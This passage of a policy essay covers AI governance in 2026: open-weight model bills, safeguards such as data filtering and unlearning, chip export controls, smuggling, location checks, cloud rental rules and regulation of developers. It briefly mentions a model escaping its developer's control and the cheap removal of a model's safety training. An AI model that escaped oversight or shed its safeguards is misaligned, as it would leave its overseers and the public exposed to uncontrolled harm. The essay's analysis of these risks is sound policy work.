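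Congress has been busier, but most of its proposals on open models concern who may use Chinese ones. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the China FIREWALL Act, introduced the same month, would keep all Chinese open-weight models off government devices. On 20 November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures might protect the government from hidden faults in foreign software but, like the ban discussed in July, would not stop criminals from getting the models.

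Other proposals could stop a release. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have that power. OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a covered model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The bill also requires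 a new review after substantial modifications. It is hard to see whom the agency would review for an open model, because strangers make thousands of these modifications, whereas only the developer makes them to a closed model.

Anthropic's own draft bill sets a higher bar for blocking a model. The Commerce Department could do so only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable and close. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A smaller company that produced a very capable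 model cheaply, perhaps by distillation, could publish it without falling under the rules.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December, and no federal law limited which weights an American developer could publish. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promised more oversight of AI companies. The year-end push that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes was for tighter controls on chips.

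Meanwhile, support for publishing more American models has grown. The House report found that the United States lacked an open model competitive with China's on price and performance. It proposed a national initiative to offer public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for a legal safe harbour for open weights. These proposals suggest that Washington has worried mainly about which country open models come from.

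### Making open weights safer

The case for limits would be much weaker if developers could publish models that lacked dangerous abilities and could not easily acquire them. Researchers are trying to build such models by intervening at different stages of development.

One approach is to filter hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, out of the data before pretraining. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place, so removing the refusals exposes that knowledge. With filtering, there is less to expose. But someone who has both the weights and the missing material can train the model further on it or include it in a prompt. Filtering should therefore work best against people who could not find or understand the material themselves, and much less well against a state laboratory. It also suits biology better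 than hacking, because the most hazardous biology is a specialised subject, whereas finding software flaws takes similar skills to repairing them. Removing those skills would make the model worse at programming.

"Machine unlearning" tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model without training a new one. Tamper-resistant designs aim to keep a model from regaining an ability through fine-tuning. Both methods are best judged by how much data, skill and computation an attacker needs to undo them, and a safeguard that stops an attacker with an amateur's budget may not stop one with a company's. Petropoulos and colleagues think it far too early to dismiss these methods, though they note criticism that the methods weaken useful abilities or can be circumvented.

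Amodei pointed to newer research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. Modular training generally aims to concentrate a skill in one part of a network, so that a developer could, in principle, leave out the part that holds a hazardous skill before publishing the rest. How well this works depends on how cleanly the skill separates from everything else and how easily somebody could train it back in. Amodei called the research promising but cited no results, and he did not treat it as a reason to exempt open models from testing.

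Even a very good safeguard of this kind would not let the developer monitor or recall the model, but it would give the developer less reason to do so.

### The case against limits

With an open model, unlike a closed one, outsiders can look inside the network, alter it, rerun an experiment years later and publish the result without asking the developer. In the letter they signed in July 2026, Nvidia and the other companies argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a wide community is more likely to find the faults. The companies had commercial reasons to say so, but academics and non-profit researchers had told NTIA much the same in 2024. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called weights essential for several kinds of research into the safety and inner workings of models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said that open weights let many more people work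 on safety than the few employed by large developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology cited researchers who used the weights of the French model Mistral 7B to cut the computation needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

Vetted access could preserve some of this research without publication. It would suit a university with a recognised laboratory, but an unknown researcher might never get access, and a developer that chooses whom to admit may refuse its sharpest critics. It is also uncertain how much outsiders learn from weights alone. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that open models vary greatly in how well they are documented, and that more research was needed on how much scrutiny each degree of openness allows.

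The letter's economic argument is that publishing weights creates competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. A business that can take its model elsewhere is harder to overcharge. Customers can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers use open models for privileged material that must stay on the premises, and for work where a court or regulator needs an audit trail.

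Independence may be the letter's most persuasive point, because it follows from the same fact that makes publication dangerous. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, whether that user is a criminal or a hospital. Customers of closed models can lose access, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after an order from the Commerce Department. For a foreign government, this is a question of sovereignty. The letter used that word for American control of American technology, but the same reasoning applies to any country that would rather not depend on a supplier in San Francisco. Meanwhile, many American companies now depend on Chinese developers for new models. The programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and later told Congress that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

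A more basic objection is that limits are hard to enforce across borders. If the United States forbade its own developers to publish weights, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue, and American users would download their models instead. NTIA warned that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad, and that the risks would persist unless other capable countries adopted similar rules. There is little sign of a common standard. The European Union's voluntary code sets out safety measures for developers of both open and closed models to take before release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply to both, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous capabilities.

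This is a strong objection to a purely national ban on models that foreign developers can already match. It has less force for a model well ahead of all open ones, because an American developer that withholds such a model keeps the capability out of circulation until somebody catches up. Mishcon de Reya, which is sceptical of closed weights as a lasting solution, accepts that they may gain time. The amount of time depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

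American law may also be an obstacle to restrictions. Several groups told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code, although the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputes that any such general right exists. Limits aimed at the largest models would also miss harms that small ones already cause. The open models that people use to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, have well under the 10 billion parameters that NTIA's definition of a dual-use foundation model required.

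### Why Amodei rejects a ban

Amodei accepts most of the case for limits. In his post for Anthropic, he wrote that open models may well be riskier than closed ones, for the reasons given above, and he doubted the letter's claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. He still opposes a ban, partly because it would not address the danger he ranks first, an authoritarian state that trains a powerful model for its own use.

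His other reason is that openness is a poor measure of danger. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and a ban on all open models would sacrifice thousands of these to stop a few dangerous ones. He would rather test every sufficiently capable model to determine whether an open release adds risk and whether the developer can reduce it. Mishcon de Reya agrees that rules based on capability are easier to justify in law than rules based on openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable harm, not how a company distributes its product.

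Critics suspect that this would amount to a ban, because only large companies could afford the testing. Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya agrees with that structure but does not think AI companies alone should set the thresholds. The New York Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which gives the critics' suspicion some support. If that is correct, Anthropic's lobbying is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement, unless the restrictions it sought were the chip controls and measures against distillation that he openly supports.

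Amodei and the letter's signatories both reject a ban, but they differ on when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which for an open model may mean acting after the weights are published. Amodei wants models tested before release, and a compulsory test with consequences would sometimes result in a developer not publishing its weights.

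## The case for controlling compute

Compulsory tests work only on developers that a government can compel, so they would not reach the secret state programme that Amodei fears most. But the state running it would still need a great many advanced chips, which it can't download. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general argument for controlling compute. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, differed over which controls would be wise.

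### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues list four useful properties of compute: outsiders can detect it, its owner can keep others from using it, regulators can measure it, and very few companies supply it. Model weights are hard to detect, to keep from others and to measure.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, whereas a stolen or downloaded model fits on a portable drive. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. It sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power connection. However, a government could build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures do not show what the chips are computing.

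Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips, and a cloud company can end a rental. A hacker who hijacks a data centre loses it when the owner notices, but one who copies model weights keeps them for good. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method, which is pure information.

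Compute is also straightforward to measure. Inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody can count the copies of a published model. From the count and each chip type's known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, they can estimate the largest model that a cluster could train in a given time.

The supply chain is the most unusual of the four. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. A government that can influence these three companies can influence most of the world's AI hardware. Sastry and colleagues also rate the supply of trained models as concentrated, because few developers make them, but it stays concentrated only until somebody leaks or publishes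 the weights.

Controlling chips would achieve little if engineers could do without them. Scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developer uses more computation, data and weights, are evidence that they can't, at least at the frontier. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power of the training computation. If C is the computation and L the error, L is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where a is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the error by about the same percentage, and the next cut of that size takes ten times as much computation again. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computation behind the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, a state whose chip supply stands still would fall further behind each year.

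However, scaling laws predict only average error, and a particular skill can appear suddenly as a model grows. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. A chip shortage can therefore keep a state from having the strongest model of its time, but it can only delay that state from reaching a given level of dangerous capability. This makes compute controls better suited to a contest between states than to a hazard with a fixed threshold, such as a model good enough to help a novice make a biological weapon.

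### Export controls and their reversals

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance limits for chips, and sellers need its licence to send chips that exceed them to restricted countries. American law also covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can restrict sales by factories in Taiwan and South Korea. It also controls exports of chipmaking equipment, because China could otherwise use that equipment to make the chips it is not allowed to buy.

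The chronologies in AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* show that the policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
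| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issues worldwide licensing; the Trump administration abandons it days before it takes effect |
| April 2025 | Washington requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| July to September 2025 | Washington promises H20 licences; Beijing reportedly tells Chinese companies not to buy |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, and BIS starts reviewing applications case by case |
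| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips to Chinese companies abroad and shipments to five countries with a high risk of smuggling |

The H20 shows how a company can design around a limit. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but it moved data between memory and processor very quickly. Running a trained model depends heavily on that speed, because the chip must fetch weights from memory as it produces each token. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Their combined arithmetic power equals that of only about 224,000 H100s, but an H20 may be the better chip for serving customers. The controls slowed the training of Chinese models more than their use.

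The H200 decision went further, since that chip can train large models. BIS attached conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American users, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The US government also takes 25% of the sales. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, called this a shift from strict exclusion to managed access and questioned whether anyone could enforce it. House members later released data showing that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by May 2026. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the H200 under these licences.

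Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the world's AI systems should run on American technology and that American restrictions, along with Beijing's own, help Chinese chipmakers grow. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials who favoured the H200 sales similarly hoped that access to a chip one generation old would slow China's drive for chip independence while the best chips stayed out of reach. Withholding chips later would give Washington leverage only over customers who still depend on Nvidia.

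Selling chips to China cannot preserve much dependence if Beijing is determined to end it, and Beijing's behaviour suggests that it is. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had agreed to allow them, and in January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances. Nvidia also stood to earn a great deal from the sales. Even so, the worry about domestic production has some basis, since a complete ban gives every Chinese developer a reason to help Huawei improve.

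So far Huawei is a long way behind, although Huang said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. A Huawei AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. David Feith writes in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Huawei's latest chip still trails the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei has said that its next chip will be ready three quarters ahead of schedule.

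Huawei made some of its progress by exploiting gaps in the controls. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, it used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits, from TSMC. The case for restricting equipment and contract manufacturing is therefore stronger than the case for restricting finished chips alone, because those restrictions directly affect how many chips China can make for itself. But they also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain with no American parts. Sastry and colleagues expect that to be extremely hard, but if China succeeded, the United States would lose all its influence over Chinese computing.

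### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. The most thorough estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power at the middle figure and more than half at the top of the range.

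Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplied the likely number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise, by the likely sales of each. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

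Both depend on guesses. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and in one of them the evidence is a gap between the chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia could find in its data centres. The assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, and a ChinaTalk analyst later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the ChinaTalk figure started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

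Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it did happen.

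The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The case has not reached a verdict. Indictments and press reports show how so much smuggling escaped inspection. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that in December 2025 an American officer checking a company's servers at a South-East Asian warehouse saw dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real machines. Gregory Allen told a House committee that other smugglers, warned of an inspection, copied serial numbers onto different servers.

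Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, one of them in South-East Asia. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress funds the posts. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards would suit chip smuggling, because many intermediaries know about it and any one of them could report it.

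Better enforcement should matter most for large shipments, because assembling tens of thousands of chips in one place involves many people, heavy freight and a big electricity bill. It should do less to stop small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. That many chips would make no difference to the race between China and the United States, but it is close to the 64 that Moonshot recommends for running K3.

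### Checks built into the chip

An officer can inspect only a few warehouses, so Congress wants chips to help report where they are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way to detect the diversion of advanced chips sent abroad. The department would choose from options that include inspections, statements by the owner and location signals.

A location signal, or ping, can show the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. A slow connection makes a chip look further away than it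 is, but no connection can make it look closer, so a chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Kuala Lumpur unless somebody had extracted its key. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, but inspectors would then have a reason to visit if nobody explained why it had stopped replying.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying this, and he has nothing in writing to support it. But Nvidia has built location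 software, and at the end of November it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Location checks are therefore feasible in some form, but it is still unknown how well they resist a determined smuggler.

The bill has its own weaknesses. Rehman (2026), writing as a layman, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, and gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. The dummy servers suggest that allowing announced inspections is a serious weakness.

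Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious mechanisms, such as having manufacturers limit how fast chips exchange data with one another. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip that could do this quickly with only a few others would still be useful for smaller jobs. Other designs would let an authority disable a chip remotely, or require several parties to approve a very large training run. These mechanisms would control what people do with chips and not only where the chips are, but some need fundamental research first. A remote switch would also attract hackers, and a government that could turn off anybody's computing would have great power over companies and citizens. Because of these dangers, Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing.

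### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to import a chip if it can rent one in Malaysia. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, and Alibaba and ByteDance had been moving the training of their latest models to South-East Asia since the H20 restrictions of April 2025, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. K3 may have been trained this way too. The White House has said that Moonshot trained it on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, as Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation recounts in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. If so, the model that alarmed Washington in July shows that the controls left Chinese developers a legal way to use some American chips, not that they can do without them.

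The remedy is to make cloud companies check their customers. A provider asks who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and how much computing it wants, and refuses or reports customers the rules exclude. The provider can also stop a rental at any time, which a seller cannot do with an exported chip. But providers earn money from every customer they accept, so Sastry and colleagues propose that governments set the conditions and companies only enforce them.

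BIS's November 2026 rule follows this pattern. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies across linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

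Estimates of what this could achieve vary. The Institute for Progress attributes about 24% of China's AI computing power to foreign rentals and another 22% to smuggling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rentals at about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters. In its model, each tenth of the rented capacity that the rule actually blocks delays Chinese developers' access to a given amount of frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the models themselves, since developers who are behind can learn from the leaders and distil their models' outputs.

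How much the rule blocks depends on its exceptions. It does not cover systems that recommend products or videos, although ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems as well as building advanced models. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by over 60%. Officials will decide each licence application individually, without published criteria.

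The Commerce Department's claim to authority over rented computing is also new. Fedasiuk says that the department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it had no such authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would settle the question by statute, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry and foreign governments object to sweeping American power over a service that crosses borders.

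Their objection is partly practical. Companies have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, and built much of that capacity for Chinese tenants. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre operator, abandoned a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier. Analysts expect investment to slow across the region while companies wait for licences, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. Companies headquartered in America are exempt from the new licensing of shipments to the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments, and they may well take over the vacant capacity at a discount.

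A Malaysian official could fairly suspect that the rule serves American business as well as American security. That suspicion could hinder enforcement, because export officers rely on local governments to let them in. Industry officials also told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. A control on rentals therefore needs the inspections and location checks too, or it may lead operators to smuggle chips instead of renting them out.

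Congress is trying to tighten all of these controls together. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment after a period of negotiation with allies. Writing these limits into law would make it harder for a president to reverse them, as happened with the limits on the H20 and H200. None of the bills had become law when Eastland wrote.

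### How much the shortage has hurt

Chinese developers are short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage higher, at roughly sixteen to one.

The conduct of Chinese AI companies also suggests that they are short of compute. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, nearly as much as China's entire rented supply for advanced training, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers days after launching K3. Several Chinese developers are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more, according to ABC reporting cited in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

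Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months. Critics take this as a sign that the controls have failed or even backfired. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggested that scarcity had probably prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers then published openly. In testimony to the House's China committee, Kyle Chan likewise listed limited computing power among the reasons Chinese companies focus on efficiency.

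Scarcity probably did encourage efficiency, but developers with plenty of chips also have strong commercial reasons to be efficient, and they gain more from an efficient method because they have more chips to run it on. The controls also haven't been properly tested. If the Institute for Progress is right, nearly half of China's computing power in 2026 came from rentals and smuggling. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips for six leading models, and they could only have rented or smuggled those chips. The six-month gap therefore arose under leaky controls. Tighter ones might widen it, though the US government has changed course so often on the H20 and H200 that it may not keep them tight for long.

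### Thresholds in law

Export controls deny chips to certain buyers. A milder policy uses training compute to identify the models whose developers should follow extra rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

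A developer can estimate the total with simple arithmetic. For every token of training text, each active weight takes part in about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. The computation is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 50 billion active weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs

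6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than half of the European line. The developer could train the same model on about 33 trillion tokens before crossing it. A model with K3's 104 billion active weights would cross at 16 trillion.

The same calculation helps to judge the limit in the November rental rule. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 750 of them working at 40% of that speed would finish training the smaller model in about 174 days. A Chinese company could therefore still train a respectable model without its supplier needing a licence, but it could not train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful.

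A compute threshold is convenient because everyone knows roughly where a model will fall before training starts, when nobody can yet test what it can do. But it is a crude measure of danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because small ones might help to design weapons. The count also misses changes made after training almost entirely. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

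A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so some models that would once have exceeded the threshold will fall below it. The simple formula leaves out the computation behind a stronger model whose answers a developer used for distillation. Legislators can revise the threshold or add rules based on how much a company spends. But a count of operations is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, and it lets regulators select a few models for closer review without burdening the many small developers.

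## The case for regulating developers and their customers

Some people would select companies for closer review, rather than use a compute threshold to select models. The developer of a closed model decides what to train, whom to serve, what to record and when to switch the model off, so it can see and stop misuse that nobody else can. This kind of regulation would hold developers to account for how they make those decisions, including how well they check their customers.

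### Why a company may be easier to regulate than a model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out the argument. Entity-based rules apply to a company because of what it is or what it spends, regardless of the properties of any one model. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he worked for the White House or OpenAI.

Their example of the alternative is SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the time the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it spends more computation on each question. The bill's count of training operations would not have included this computation, which happens during inference. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly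 have fallen below the bill's threshold.

Training operations are also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include a run that failed and had to restart, or the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when training ends. Legislators could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and a developer near the threshold would prefer the answers that kept it below.

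A rule could instead apply to any model that has a dangerous ability. This would give developers, who do most of the testing for such abilities, a reason not to test, because they would face new duties if they found one.

Spending is easier to track. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They think only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, and they expect that group to change more slowly than the methods those companies use. A legislator with no technical training could keep a spending threshold up to date.

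Proponents of regulating AI developers compare them with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail. Drugs, in contrast, are approved one by one, since a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

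Some dangers do not come from any single model, so testing each model before release would miss them. A spy might steal a training method, or an unvetted employee might sabotage the systems that monitor other systems. A developer might use a powerful model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, without releasing it. The same developer might also have a capable model with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker one with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

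Regulating uses instead would place the burden on far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a Texas bill that required risk plans from companies using AI in important decisions. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a business might have needed a risk plan before advertising a job on social media. Use-based rules would also apply too late to prevent a fault that arises in training, and a customer is unlikely to detect such a fault.

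If regulation applies only above a certain level of spending, a company could try to escape it by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one in fields such as banking and labour law. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few companies are near the frontier.

### Developers that the trigger would miss

The more serious objection is that a high spending threshold exempts small developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company that spends a tenth of the threshold could publish a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, and none of these rules would apply to that company.

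Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that the largest developers will still create risks of their own, because the most capable models will show new dangers first and the public will need to learn about those dangers from the companies that encounter them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A separate rule might work while only a few companies can build such models. After that, governments could restrict who may possess a powerful model, but they fear for personal liberty and doubt that restrictions would work without close cooperation between states. They would rather spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

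The reply is sound, but it implies that entity-based regulation is suited only to the period when the leading developers alone have a dangerous ability. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly others catch up. Until they do, the policy could achieve a lot, because the leading developers are few and American law can reach them.

Foreign developers are a harder case, since many of them are large and well known. A government can make safety duties a condition of doing business in its territory, which gives it some leverage over a company that wants customers there but little over one that only publishes weights, as Moonshot can do from Beijing. Regulating American developers alone could also make foreign open models cheaper by comparison, although the effect may be small if the duties fall only on companies that spend billions.

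Tech Policy Press published an argument for closing part of this gap by giving developers the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish their weights. That would stop an American company from avoiding regulation by publishing its weights, but the duty would be harder for developers of open models to meet because they cannot monitor their users.

### What developers would have to do

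Ball and Ramakrishnan describe entity-based regulation as ranging from simple disclosure to rules like those for nuclear power plants, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. They recommend some form of disclosure and take no position on the rest.

Disclosure rules show the advantage of regulating the company rather than each model. If a developer must report on every new model, the law has to define what counts as new, which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine their existing models. A regulated company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and report separately before any decision likely to increase the danger.

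An audit checks whether the company does what it says. An outside auditor compares the safety procedures with test records and access logs, interviews staff and reports any differences. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest bringing auditors in for especially risky decisions, and having a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. The weak point is access, because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can confirm little more than that the paperwork is in order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that there is no agreement on how much access an outside evaluator needs.

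Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority about a serious failure within a set time. Other developers may have the same weakness, and a regulator who sees several reports can recognise a pattern where each company would see only an isolated mishap. The law has to define an incident broadly enough to include near misses, or reports will arrive only after somebody has been hurt.

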